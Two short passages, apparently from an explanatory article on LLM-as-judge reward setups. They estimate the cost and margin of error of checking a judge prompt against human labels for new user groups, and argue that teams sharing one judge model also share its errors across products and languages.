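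A developer can check whether a prompt works for a new group by collecting a small set of human labels. If the judge agrees with the human labels on 80% of 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. At the price for conversational preferences, those labels would cost $260 to $310, so checking ten groups would cost about $3,000, far less than collecting a new training set for each. The developer would have to repeat the check as the policy changes.

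Teams that use the same language model as a judge also share its mistakes. Two teams that write their own reward functions will usually make different errors, so a user whom one product serves badly can try the other. With a shared judge, both products may serve the same group of users badly. Testing the judge in English might not reveal this problem, because the reward models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested performed so unevenly across languages.
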